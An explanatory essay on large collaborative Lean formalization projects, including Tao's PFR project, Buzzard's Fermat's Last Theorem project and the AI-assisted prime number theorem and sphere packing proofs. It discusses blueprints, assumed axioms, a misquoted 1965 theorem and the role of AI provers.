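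Several times a week, Tao posted a list of open tasks with brief comments on each, and people claimed a lemma by replying. Volunteers had finished most of the previous list in about 48 hours when Tao (2023) posted *New version of "outstanding tasks"* on 22 November. Kalle Kytölä had proved that τ has a minimum, the first of the three nodes above. Jonas Bayer had claimed the lemma that a variable with small entropy must take some value with high probability. The final step uses this lemma to find the coset that overlaps A. Five days later, Tao (2023) added documentation and administrative tasks to the list in *Outstanding tasks, version 4.0*. Tasks were coordinated only through a chat thread, and two people once did the same task. Buzzard suggested opening a separate ticket for every node so that people could claim nodes in real time.

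On 20 November Commelin asked, based on the colours of the graph, whether the project was about half done. Dillies thought the graph made the project look further along than it was, because every small entropy lemma near the start had its own node. Tao replied that many of the later theorems needed only half a dozen of these lemmas and some algebra. The project was then about a third of the way through the time it eventually took, so the colours somewhat overstated its progress.

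Lean accepted the final theorem with no `sorry` on 5 December. Tao (2023), in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, thanked 19 contributors by name. He estimated that he had written about 5% of the code himself, because he spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating people. He found this encouraging, since it suggests that mathematicians can lead such a project even if they know only enough Lean to state lemmas, not prove them.

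Formalization turned up only some very minor typos in the paper, which didn't surprise Tao much, as he and his co-authors had gone over the text several times. The blueprint had more mistakes, but they were easy to fix. Tao had sometimes left out standard hypotheses, such as that a function is measurable, and had drawn some of the dependencies incorrectly. Contributors also rephrased a few of the paper's lemmas. For example, where the paper constructs a better pair of variables, the blueprint starts from the best pair and derives an inequality about it, which is logically equivalent but less intuitive. Because the paper had no serious errors, the project didn't test how well formalization catches them.

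A project can also fully check a theorem without finishing its blueprint. A copy of Tao's *PFR Blueprint* (2024) dated four months after the project's completion still has a proof that begins "Need some converse form of Jensen", although the kernel had already accepted a complete proof of the theorem.

### Accepting proofs from strangers

One of the 19 people whom Tao thanked appears only as "llllvvuu", a self-described hobbyist who hadn't found a way to engage with mathematics since college. In an ordinary collaboration, somebody would have had to judge this person's competence or recheck their work line by line. In this project, a contributor proposed a change to the shared files, and a server rebuilt the project to check whether anything had broken. If the change proved an existing lemma with no `sorry` and no new axiom, it didn't matter who had written it.

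Rémy Degenne, who wrote more than 5,000 lines for the project, considered the automatic rebuild essential. Without it, he said, someone could edit a file that still looked fine without realizing that ten other files no longer worked. Tao admitted that he had broken the project many times by using his administrator privileges to skip the check.

This arrangement removes the need to trust people's proofs, but not their definitions or statements. A wrong definition of Ruzsa distance could have passed the rebuild, like the faulty `Divides`, so someone who knew the mathematics still had to review any change to a definition or statement. This is much less work than refereeing proofs, because definitions and statements take up far fewer lines and most contributions don't change them.

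Contributors, many of them from outside additive combinatorics, also needed statements they could work from. Floris van Doorn, an experienced Lean user, thought they could manage because the blueprint was so detailed (at least "for a Lean expert"). Tao came to think of the blueprint as a kind of Lean pseudocode that humans compile. Massot replied to Tao that even experts lose hours to silly technical problems, but that in his experience the real obstacle to formalization is vague mathematical understanding. On this view, the detail saved time mainly because it forced Tao to make the mathematics explicit before anyone started coding.

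### What it cost

Some twenty people shared the work on PFR, so the three weeks understate the total effort. Tao (2023) gave no overhead figure for PFR, but for an earlier project that he formalized mostly alone, he put it at about 20 to 1, with a line such as "this can be rearranged as" taking him about 20 minutes. In PFR too, the mathematically interesting parts were fairly straightforward to formalize, while the "obvious" steps took longest. At one point Tao was struggling to show that if three random variables are jointly independent, then any two of them are independent, a fact that would go unproved in a paper. Degenne's 5,000 lines all concerned the notions of entropy that the paper recalls in an appendix, not the main argument.

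Some of this work only has to be done once. The project's website, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, lists 22 files that don't depend on the rest and are good candidates for Mathlib, on subjects such as conditional probability and independence. The next project that needs entropy can build on these files.

Massot warned against concluding that mathematicians could now formalize research as it appears. At least 2,000 mathematics papers had come out during those three weeks, so even if most weren't worth formalizing, he saw a gap of about a factor of 1,000 between publication and formalization. Not everyone can attract volunteers so easily. "Today if you are Peter Scholze or Terence Tao", he wrote, you can launch a project and have 15 people working on it at once. The sphere eversion project and a project on a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem, which finished at almost the same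 time as PFR, drew no such rush of volunteers and took much longer. Commelin added that nobody yet knew how mathematics departments would credit formalization when hiring.

The subject also made the project easier. Buzzard observed that a new combinatorics paper can be full of ideas while "flying relatively close to the axioms", whereas one in algebraic number theory may depend on thousands of pages of earlier results. PFR needed a lot of groundwork in probability, but nothing as extensive as condensed sets. The project was close to a best case for this way of working because it had a famous leader, an elementary proof and several probability experts among the volunteers.

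### Changing a proof that Lean has checked

After the main theorem was finished, volunteers worked on its consequences and on improving the bound. These tasks are quite different tests of how easily people can build on a checked proof.

Proving a consequence of a theorem requires only the theorem's final statement. In the last week of November, at Thomas Bloom's suggestion, Tao (2023), in *Outstanding tasks, version 5.0*, added a corollary that computer scientists use. Suppose a function f from one space of bit strings to another is nearly linear, meaning that f(x) + f(y) − f(x+y) takes at most K values. Then f is the sum of a linear function and a function whose number of values is at most a constant times a power of K. The argument takes about half a page on paper, and contributors had finished it by 6 December. Bloom (2023), in *Weak PFR over the integers*, then wrote the plan for a longer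 corollary, which takes three and a half pages and mostly reuses the project's entropy lemmas. Neither corollary required anyone to reopen the main proof.

Improving the exponent requires changes inside the proof. The final exponent is 1/η + 3, so a larger η gives a better theorem. Most of the blueprint's lemmas about minimizing pairs are stated with η as a variable, and its value hardly matters until the last line, which requires 8η + η² < 1. That holds up to about η = 1/8.12, so the original argument already gives an exponent of roughly 11.12, which the authors rounded up to 12. At η = 1/8 the proof fails because the expression is 1.016. Jyun-Jie Liao, a computer scientist at Cornell, tightened an estimate near the end so that the argument works for every η below 1/8, which brings the exponent down to 11. The facts about entropy, the triangle inequality and most of the later lemmas are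 unchanged.

On 9 December, Tao announced in *PFR extensions* (2023) that he would add Liao's change to the blueprint, and called it a relatively minor modification. He had estimated that volunteers could finish each such extension in days if they kept up their earlier pace, but doubted that the benefit would justify the effort as clearly as it had for the main theorem. The project's third phase later started from the exponent 11.

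That phase went much more slowly. Liao (2024), in *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in F₂ⁿ*, reached an exponent of 9 by what he called "a few simple modifications" of the original proof. The main gain came from bounding the number of cosets directly instead of passing through the entropy version. Tao reported in *New PFR papers* (2024) that he and Liao had agreed that same month to try formalizing it, together with a generalization from bit strings to other groups. He opened the phase on 12 May with *New PFR bounds, outstanding tasks V1* (2024), which divided the generalization into 46 definitions, lemmas and theorems. He had to restart it in November, and counted about 46 nodes still to be filled in in *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 3.0* (2024). On 2 May 2025, he reported in *Outstanding tasks for PFR III, version 4.0* (2025) that the exponent 9 was complete, thanks to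 "heroic efforts" by Sébastien Gouëzel. The generalization was about half done, with 18 uses of `sorry` left.

Volunteers needed about a year for a simple modification of a proof they had first formalized in three weeks. Fewer people were working on it, and Tao had told them to expect a slower pace and no "speed run", so the delay probably had little to do with the difficulty of the change. A checked proof is easier to modify, but the work still depends on people wanting to do it.

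### AI tools then and since

AI played a small part in 2023. Tao used GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. He had formalized a quantity called I₁, which measures how far two of the sums in the main argument are from being independent. When he described the similar quantity I₂ in an English comment, Copilot correctly adapted his earlier line. It did the same for an estimate of I₂. Tao said he was beginning to learn this trick. Volunteers wrote the proofs, and Scott Morrison complained that press coverage made it sound as though humans had played no part.

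The day after the project finished, Siddhartha Gadgil suggested that a blueprint would be a good thing for GPT-4 to write. Tao thought language models might help with each stage of translation, from ordinary mathematics to a blueprint and from a blueprint to Lean, under the supervision of people and formal checkers. He considered this significantly more feasible than translating straight from English to Lean. (AI systems that write their own plans came later.)

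Researchers have since turned the project's lemmas into test problems for AI provers. The benchmark *miniCTX* (2024) includes 51 theorems from PFR for development and another 51 for testing, plus a set for proofs that depend on several files. Unlike competition problems, these require a prover to work with definitions that may be new to it, such as Ruzsa distance, and to find lemmas elsewhere in the project. *RLMEval* (2025) also takes its problems from Lean blueprint projects.

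A prover that does well on such a benchmark has done the volunteers' part, which was to prove lemmas that Tao had already chosen and the contributors had already stated correctly. High scores by recent models also warrant some caution, because the complete proofs have been public since 2023 and may be in the models' training data.

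## The Imperial College project on Fermat's Last Theorem, a proof that assumes older results

Fermat's Last Theorem states that if a, b, c and n are positive integers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993 and completed it with Richard Taylor. Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, puts the full proof at 2,000 to 3,000 pages. The papers by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles account for only about 150 of them, and the rest are in the works those papers cite.

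Buzzard, a former student of Taylor, leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. When he applied for funding in 2023, a typical formalization covered a few hundred pages at most, so he promised only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians already knew in the 1980s. He compares this to formalizing the Wiles and Taylor–Wiles papers without their references. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, is paying for the work from October 2024 until September 2029, according to the project's page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. The grant is worth £1 million.

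Buzzard wants to test Lean on a very large proof, to define in it the objects of the Langlands program (a body of conjectures central to modern number theory), and to give people a version of the proof they can explore. He doesn't expect to find a mistake in the proof.

### From a counterexample to a contradiction

Buzzard asked Taylor for the cleanest proof available in the 2020s, with as little analysis as possible. When the project launched in April 2024, *On the ingredients for Fermat* (Buzzard, 2024) described Taylor's answer, for which no written reference existed.

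If the theorem holds for an exponent m, it holds for every multiple of m, because a^(mk) = (a^k)^m. Every n ≥ 3 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, and Fermat and Euler dealt with 4 and 3. So suppose that a^ℓ + b^ℓ = c^ℓ for some prime ℓ ≥ 5. After some adjustment of signs, this counterexample produces an elliptic curve, known as the Frey curve:

y² = x(x − a^ℓ)(x + b^ℓ).

Points on an elliptic curve can be added. The points that give zero when ℓ copies are added together form a two-dimensional space over the integers mod ℓ. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute these points, so each symmetry gives a 2×2 matrix mod ℓ. Together, these matrices form a Galois representation. Because the curve is built from ℓth powers, its representation is unusually simple, or "hardly ramified". Roughly, this means that only 2 and ℓ can have repeated factors in the number system generated by the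 points' coordinates. For example, 2 has a repeated factor among the numbers x + yi, where x and y are integers, because 2 = −i(1 + i)².

The proof now splits into two cases. In the first, the representation is reducible, meaning that all the matrices preserve some line in the space. After a little work, one finds a rational point of order ℓ on the Frey curve or on a closely related curve. That curve also has four rational points with 2P = 0, so it has at least 4ℓ ≥ 20 rational points of finite order. This contradicts a theorem Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s, which implies that an elliptic curve over the rationals has at most 16 such points.

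If there is no such line, the representation is irreducible, and the argument is much longer. It uses automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. In Taylor's setting they are simply functions from a finite set to the complex numbers, which keeps analysis out of the definition. The main tool is a modularity lifting theorem: under certain conditions, if a representation mod a prime comes from an automorphic form, so does a more detailed version of it, called a lift. The steps are roughly these:

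1. Over some larger number system F, find an elliptic curve A with the same points of order ℓ as the Frey curve and, for another prime p, points of order p with an especially simple structure.
2. Apply the lifting theorem at p to show that A comes from an automorphic form. Over F, the Frey curve's representation then does too.
3. Lift that representation from the integers mod ℓ to the ℓ-adic numbers, which keep track of all powers of ℓ at once, and apply the lifting theorem again.
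4. Use a trick of Taylor's to place the lift in a family with one member for each prime, and take the member at 3.
5. Use results of Jean-Marc Fontaine and Andrew Odlyzko to bound the size of a number system attached to this member. The bound is too small for an irreducible representation, which is a contradiction.

Wiles's original argument worked at the primes 3 and 5 and needed two deep theorems, by Langlands and Tunnell and by Ribet. Taylor's route avoids both. It still needs several others, which Buzzard plans to state and leave for someone else to prove:

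| Result | Its job in the proof | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur's theorem | Excludes the reducible case | Assume |
| Cyclic base change | Moves automorphic forms between number systems | Assume |
| Jacquet–Langlands correspondence | Moves them between different algebras | Assume |
| Galois representations attached to automorphic forms | Connects the two sides of the lifting theorem | Assume |
| Modularity lifting theorem | Used in steps 2 and 3 | Prove |

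### What the graph proves while some nodes are assumed

If the project succeeds, Lean will have checked an implication:

(Mazur's theorem and cyclic base change and … ) ⇒ Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether the older results the proof assumes are true. Buzzard wants them listed explicitly, so that readers know exactly what they're being asked to accept.

There are two simple ways to write such an implication in Lean. One is to make the older results hypotheses of the theorem, where anyone reading the final statement can see them. The other is to declare them as axioms. Buzzard (2025), in *accelerating FLT (with tactics or AI)*, pointed to a file in the project's "Assumptions" folder that does this for Mazur's theorem. In the small example about divisibility by 6, it would look like this:

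```lean
axiom div_by_three (n : ℕ) : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)
```

Once the other two lemmas have proofs, `#print axioms div_by_six` lists `div_by_three` beside the standard axioms. This is more informative than `sorry`, because the command lists fifty declared axioms by name but shows only a single `sorryAx` for fifty missing proofs. The blueprint's colours are less helpful. Buzzard notes that two adjacent nodes in the first chapter of his graph are both blue, although the project must prove one (Wiles's theorem) and plans to assume the other (Mazur's).

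The axiom report gives the names of the assumptions but can't tell anyone whether they're true. Suppose somebody assumes the false lemma about 4 from earlier:

```lean
axiom div_by_four (n : ℕ) : 4 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)

theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 3 ≤ n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  absurd (div_by_four 1) (by decide)
```

This is a one-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. At n = 1 the axiom implies that 4 divides 6. Lean can calculate that it doesn't, and anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel accepts the proof, and the only sign of the problem is the name `div_by_four` in the axiom report.

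Contributors trying to prove a false lemma marked `sorry` eventually get stuck, but nobody on the project is trying to prove the assumed nodes, so a false one could remain for years. An honest team wouldn't deliberately exploit a false assumption, but one step of a long argument could use a case where it fails. If someone later corrected the statement, the proof might need little repair, provided the argument had used only true cases.

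The danger in a final theorem is a statement that is too weak, like the one with the faulty `Divides`. An assumption that is too weak is harmless, because the proof will get stuck, but one that is too strong can make the whole implication worthless. Assumptions also change which definitions people have to check. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a wrong definition of an automorphic form partway through a complete proof couldn't make it false. In the Imperial project, such an error could make an assumption false, so someone who knows the subject has to read every definition that the assumptions mention.

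Other number theorists also formalize proofs that assume older results. *Second derivatives of p-adic L-functions and the Shafarevich–Tate group* (2026) comes with a partial Lean proof that starts from a short list of statements quoted from the literature. A referee who accepts the list doesn't have to check the deductions from it. The proof assumes these statements because Mathlib has no p-adic L-functions and no Selmer group of an elliptic curve, so a complete formalization would be a far larger project.

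### A misquoted theorem from 1965

Buzzard had suggested that Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández formalize the theory of divided powers. A divided power behaves like xⁿ/n! in settings where division by n! may be impossible. In the 3-adic integers, for example, one can divide by 2 but not by 3, so 3³/3! = 9/2 makes sense there but 1³/3! = 1/6 does not.

Algebraic geometers need divided powers because integrating Tⁿ gives Tⁿ⁺¹/(n+1), and the denominators cause trouble. Pierre Berthelot used them to build crystalline cohomology, a tool for studying equations using a prime p. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) explains that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem requires only part of this theory, including a construction called the divided power envelope. This construction is used to build a ring that identifies the right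 kind of Galois representation.

The envelope depends on a theorem that Norbert Roby published in 1965. Let M be a module over a ring R (like a vector space, but with scalars from a ring). Roby constructed an algebra Γ_R(M) with a symbol for each "xⁿ/n!" and claimed that it has genuine divided powers. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández found a gap in his proof while formalizing it. Buzzard described the gap on his blog, Xena, in December 2024, two months into the grant.

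Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, trace the gap to Lemma 8 of Roby's paper. The lemma needs to know what happens to the algebra when one enlarges the scalars from R to a bigger ring S. The correct rule, which Roby had proved himself in an earlier paper, is

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M),

where S ⊗ M is M with its scalars enlarged. In Lemma 8 he quoted it as

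S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M),

forgetting to enlarge M on the right. One can see that this is wrong by taking R to be the real numbers and both S and M to be the complex numbers. The part of Γ_R(M) of degree 1 is M itself, so in degree 1 the left side has dimension 2 over the complex numbers and the right side has dimension 1. Roby then used the false rule to construct divided powers.

Roby's theorem was still true. An appendix to a book by Berthelot and Arthur Ogus already sketched a sound proof along similar lines, and the two formalizers worked out their own version. They start with a free module (one with a basis) over a ring of polynomials with integer coefficients. This sits inside a larger module where division by n! is allowed, so xⁿ/n! makes sense, and they show that these values stay inside the smaller algebra. They then pass to quotients to reach the module they want, checking each time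 that the divided powers carry over. The file is about 900 lines long. In December 2025 it still used another of Roby's propositions, about free modules, as an axiom, so the repaired proof showed only that the theorem follows from that proposition.

Buzzard's plan allows a team to assume any result known by the 1980s, including Roby's theorem. A team that did so would have missed the gap that made the published proof wrong, but its assumption would still have been true. This is mildly reassuring about assuming results that many experts have used for decades, because a bad proof of a well-used theorem can often be repaired.

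The type of mistake is less reassuring, because Roby miscopied his own correct theorem. Anyone who writes an assumption into Lean is also copying a theorem from the literature, usually into a far less familiar language. If someone had declared Roby's misquoted rule as an axiom, the kernel would have accepted it and anything correctly deduced from it.

### Too few definitions

Buzzard learned from the project's first six months that he needed to "write more LaTeX, state more sorries, and set more tasks", because this brought in other people. He blamed much of the delay on distractions such as giving lectures elsewhere.

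Kevin Buzzard spent most of 2025 with several collaborators defining a space of automorphic forms and proving that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so he could have assumed it under the project's rules, but he wanted some of the objects in the proof to end up in Mathlib. By April 2026 the proof of finite-dimensionality had no `sorry` left.

In early 2026 he turned to working out the argument from the top down in a course of lectures at Imperial. The lectures reduced the theorem to statements from the 1980s plus the modularity lifting theorem. He planned to present the proof of the lifting theorem in three more lectures, and then he or his student Andrew Yang would formalize it. Next he wanted a blueprint that starts with Fermat's Last Theorem and works down towards the assumptions. He warned that contributors would probably need to be at least PhD students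 in number theory, a much smaller group than the volunteers who joined PFR.

The main difficulty was missing definitions. Buzzard complained in 2024 that week after week he heard number theorists present theorems that nobody could state in Lean. His 2026 list of objects missing from Mathlib includes automorphic forms for 2×2 matrices and Shimura varieties, the geometric spaces behind many of the older results. A project that assumes a theorem can avoid defining objects that appear only in the theorem's proof. For example, Mathlib already had the definitions needed to state Mazur's theorem but lacked the models of modular curves needed to prove it. But assuming a theorem about automorphic forms still requires a correct definition of an automorphic form.

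### Offers of help from AI

Buzzard regularly declined offers to use AI provers on the project's small lemmas. He explained in December 2025 that these lemmas mostly didn't exist yet, because most of the gaps in the proof were big theorems. When he broke one up, people quickly proved the few small lemmas that appeared. He also worried about maintenance. Mathlib doesn't guarantee that old code will keep working when it changes, so someone would have to maintain "a crappy unidiomatic ten-times-as-many-lines-as-it-should-be proof" for years. He suggested that anyone with a powerful AI prover try Mazur's paper instead, since nobody was working on the results the project assumes.

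In the Fermat project, the quality of a proof matters even after the kernel has accepted it, because the project is to run for five years and is also meant to contribute to a library. The style of a stranger's proof hardly mattered in the PFR project, which took three weeks.

Buzzard tested AI on the definition of Hilbert modular forms, which he would need. The first attempt was wrong, the second less wrong and the third nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. He argued that the AI formalizations then making news had used only definitions that were already in Mathlib or easy to write. He tested only one definition and didn't name the system, so this is weak evidence about AI in general. But a nearly right definition is a hazard in a project with assumed nodes, for the reasons above.

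He was more open to AI by the summer. He organized a workshop in London for 6–10 July 2026, funded by Logos Research, a technology company that had proposed using AI to formalize the prerequisites he was assuming and perhaps parts of the main argument.

In April he had been confident that the project would reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s by 2029, but he couldn't see how to formalize everything by then. In August, Anthropic's AI model Claude produced a complete proof in eleven days. According to Anthropic, the proof built on the Imperial project's code as well as on Mathlib.

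### What the project still owes

In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and said he still had work to do. He had promised the EPSRC two things besides reducing Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s.

One is a series of additions to Mathlib, still in progress, covering fundamental objects of modern number theory. The other, which Buzzard considers perhaps the most important, is a "dynamic document" that lets people explore the modern proof. He imagines readers opening a node to see the argument behind it and closing it when they've seen enough. Massot's software couldn't yet do this in April, when even the graphs for the first two chapters of the blueprint weren't connected to each other. Buzzard doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document. Claude followed an account of the original proof from 1995, not Taylor's modern route.

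The complete proof makes the Imperial project's implication trivial to prove. Once Lean has a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with no extra assumptions, one can prove "Mazur's theorem and the others imply Fermat's Last Theorem" by ignoring the assumptions and citing the finished theorem. The kernel would accept that proof as readily as one that took five years of work on the modern argument. The project can still add definitions that other number theorists can use and an explanation of how the modern proof works, and people will have to judge both for themselves.

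## The prime number theorem and sphere packing, human plans finished by an AI prover

Buzzard turned down AI provers because the Imperial project had so few small lemmas for them to prove. Two other Lean projects had many. One was formalizing the prime number theorem, and the other Maryna Viazovska's proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions, part of the work that won her a Fields Medal in 2022. In both projects, people wrote the plan and much of the code, and Gauss, an AI prover from the start-up Math, Inc., finished the proof.

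### The prime number theorem, plain and strong

Let θ(x) be the sum of the natural logarithms of all primes up to x. For example, θ(10) = log 2 + log 3 + log 5 + log 7 ≈ 5.3, θ(100) ≈ 83.7 and θ(1000) ≈ 956. The prime number theorem states that θ(x)/x tends to 1, which means that roughly one in log x of the numbers near x is prime.

This doesn't tell us how quickly the ratio approaches 1, but the strong form of the theorem does. Tao (2026), in *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network*, writes it as

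θ(x) = x + O(x exp(−c√(log x))).

There are positive constants c and C such that, for large x, θ(x) differs from x by at most Cx exp(−c√(log x)). Mathematicians usually leave such constants unspecified because they are tedious to compute.

The usual proofs use the Riemann zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1 and extends to other complex numbers s. For the plain theorem, they rely on the function having no zeros on the line where the real part of s is 1. The strong form also needs a region to the left of that line with no zeros, which takes much more work in complex analysis.

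*Gauss* (Lichtman and Han, 2025) reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University and Tao set the strong form of the prime number theorem as a challenge in January 2024. Their project, PNT+, also aims at other theorems of analytic number theory, such as the Chebotarev density theorem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that the project had a Lean proof of the plain theorem by early 2025. It also notes that Song and Yao had already announced a proof of the strong form in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

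Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that much of the project's progress came from software engineers with a few spare hours at weekends. Workshop participants then spent five eight-hour days proving the remaining goals, and Kontorovich added the last step.

In May 2025 Kontorovich tried AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's AI prover, on some of the open tasks. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) describes one of them, a lemma that the zeta function has absolute value at least 1 near s = 1 (excluding the point itself). On paper, the lemma follows immediately from the fact, already in Mathlib, that the function blows up there. AlphaProof's proof was a very long chain of steps that even an expert could barely follow. Kontorovich didn't mind, because he knew the lemma was true and only needed a proof that Lean would accept.

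AlphaProof can also expose false lemmas in a plan, because it searches for proofs of a statement and its negation at the same time.

### What Gauss added in three weeks

Math, Inc. announced a Lean proof of the strong form of the prime number theorem in September 2025, after about three weeks of work. The company says on its project page that the proof has about 25,000 lines, with about 1,100 theorems and definitions.

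Kontorovich splits formalizing a proof into four roles: a decomposer breaks the argument into small steps, a translator states them in Lean, a solver proves them, and a conductor decides what to do when something fails. For the strong form, the mathematician Jared Lichtman of Math, Inc. was the decomposer, and Gauss was the translator and solver.

Auguste Poiroux, who works for Math, Inc. and is a doctoral student in Lausanne, gave a more detailed account on the Lean community's chat (*Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, 2025). Gauss wrote the four files on complex analysis, logarithmic derivatives, the zeta function and the zero-free region. Three more files came from PNT+. Math, Inc. changed a few of their statements to fit the stronger conclusion and used Gauss to repair the proofs. According to Poiroux, Math, Inc. hadn't trained Gauss on PNT+.

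People wrote the blueprint, though a language model drafted some of the informal proofs in it. They also kept revising it. When Gauss failed to prove a statement, it produced an analysis of what had gone wrong, and Poiroux listed three kinds of cause:

- The Lean statement didn't match the one on paper.
- The step was too big, in which case a mathematician added intermediate statements. One lemma, that a certain integral is an antiderivative, ended up with a whole dependency graph of its own.
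- The statement on paper was itself incorrect.

The blueprint therefore gave Gauss considerable guidance. Adam Topaz, who had worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, noted that most of its lemmas would be left implicit in an ordinary proof, and thought it "pretty generous" to call the plan high-level. Poiroux agreed that the blueprint was dense, but said that Gauss had improved during the project and could handle larger gaps nearer the final theorem.

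Gauss worked mainly from the simplest lemmas upwards, so a wrong statement low in the graph could affect later work. Jason Rute, a regular contributor to the discussion, gave a toy example. Suppose a step needs the fact that ½ < 1, and the translator writes:

```lean
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean treats these as natural numbers by default, and division of natural numbers rounds down, so the theorem reduces to 0 < 1, which is true but useless for a step about real numbers. Poiroux confirmed that mistakes like this had happened a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemma in later steps and sometimes used it. Often the misstated lemma couldn't be proved at all, and people had to step in. They also checked the most important Lean statements by hand.

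Rute thought it unfair to compare Gauss's three weeks with the 18 months that volunteers had spent on PNT+, since many of the volunteers were learning Lean as they went and other people had formalized the plain theorem faster. Gauss also started from the volunteers' code. Still, the work showed that an AI prover could fill in thousands of lines of unfamiliar complex analysis, provided a mathematician kept breaking the steps into smaller ones.

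### The densest packing in eight dimensions

A sphere packing is a set of balls of radius r/2 whose centres are all at least r apart. Its density is the proportion of space that the balls fill (more precisely, the upper limit of the proportion they fill of a ball around the origin, as that ball grows). Thomas Hales proved in 1998 that no packing in three dimensions is denser than the one greengrocers use to stack oranges, and checking his proof by computer took more than a decade.

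In eight dimensions, the best packing centres its balls at the points of the E₈ lattice, whose eight coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, and add up to an even number. The points (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½) both lie √2 from the origin. This is the shortest distance between any two lattice points, so the balls can have radius √2/2. The whole-number points alone form an eight-dimensional version of the stack of oranges. In this dimension, the gaps in the stack are exactly large enough to hold another ball each, and filling them doubles the density.

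The lattice has one point per unit of volume, so the density is the volume of one ball, π⁴/384, or about 25.4%. Viazovska proved in 2016 that no packing is denser.

The Lean version, given by Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, is one line:

```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

`SpherePackingConstant 8` is the supremum of the densities of all packings in eight dimensions. Reading the statement requires only a few short definitions beyond Mathlib: a packing, its balls, its density, this constant and the E₈ packing. People wrote all of them before Gauss finished the proof. The paper's prose mistakenly gives the balls radius r, which would make neighbouring balls overlap, but the Lean definition printed beside it correctly has r/2. The same mistake in the Lean file would have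 changed the meaning of the theorem.

### The Cohn–Elkies bound

The project's blueprint, *Sphere Packing in Lean*, relies on a theorem that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. It turns a question about every possible packing into a search for one function. Rescale the packing so that its centres are at least 1 apart. Let f be a smooth, rapidly decreasing function on d-dimensional space that isn't zero everywhere, and let f̂ be its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. If f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at distance 1 or more from the origin, and f̂ is never negative, then every packing has density at most

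f(0)/f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius ½).

The proof is short when the centres form a lattice. Suppose the lattice has one centre per volume V. By the Poisson summation formula, the sum of f over the lattice equals 1/V times the sum of f̂ over a second lattice, called the dual. On the left, every term except f(0) is zero or negative, so the sum is at most f(0). On the right, no term is negative, so the total is at least f̂(0)/V. Hence 1/V ≤ f(0)/f̂(0), and multiplying by the volume of a ball gives the bound. A similar argument works for any packing that repeats periodically, and periodic packings can come arbitrarily close to the best density.

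The bound is a good one to test in one dimension. Let f(x) be 1 − |x| between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. This function has corners, but the argument still works. Its Fourier transform is (sin πy / πy)², which is never negative. Both functions equal 1 at zero, and a "ball" of radius ½ is an interval of length 1, so the bound on density is 1. Intervals laid end to end fill the whole line, so the bound is exact.

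The bound is exact because f and f̂ are both zero at every whole number except 0. For E₈, which is its own dual, the function and its Fourier transform must both vanish at every lattice point except the origin. These points lie at distances √2, √4, √6 and so on from the origin. Viazovska was the first to find a way to write down such a function.

### Viazovska's function

She built it from two functions, a and b. The Fourier transform leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b, so once the two are known, so is the transform of any mixture of them. At distances greater than √2,

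a(x) = −4 sin²(π‖x‖²/2) × (an integral),

and b has the same form. The sine is zero whenever ‖x‖², the squared distance from the origin, is an even number, which is where the zeros have to be. The mixture is

g = (πi/8640) a + (i/240π) b.

The remaining step is to check the signs of g and its Fourier transform. This reduces to proving two inequalities, φ₀ + (36/π²)ψ > 0 and φ₀ − (36/π²)ψ > 0, where φ₀ and ψ are the functions inside the two integrals.

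Viazovska made φ₀ and ψ out of modular forms and their relatives, functions of a complex variable with so many symmetries that their first few coefficients determine them. Identities between such functions can therefore be proved with very little calculation. For example, the blueprint needs the identity Δ = (E₄³ − E₆²)/1728, which relates three standard modular forms. Written as power series in q, both sides begin with 0 + q. The forms of this type with constant term 0 make up a one-dimensional space, so the two sides must be equal. In Lean, the team first had to prove how large such spaces are, using a non-standard proof because Mathlib lacked the usual tools.

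### Two years of human work

The project grew out of a lecture Buzzard gave in Lausanne in November 2023. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, he introduced Viazovska to Sidharth Hariharan, a third-year undergraduate on an exchange from Imperial, who wanted to learn her proof by formalizing it. They began in late February 2024, and Viazovska wrote the text of the first blueprint herself. Three others joined after she announced the project that May. One of them, Seewoo Lee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had found an algebraic proof of the two inequalities. It replaced the computer-aided numerical estimates in the original paper and looked easier to formalize, so the team changed the plan.

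By January 2026 the project had about 20,000 lines of Lean. The main parts of the proof had reached different stages:

| Part of the proof | Before Gauss finished it |
|---|---|
| Statement of the theorem | Complete, with all its definitions |
| Cohn–Elkies bound | Framework built; work under way on Poisson summation in higher dimensions |
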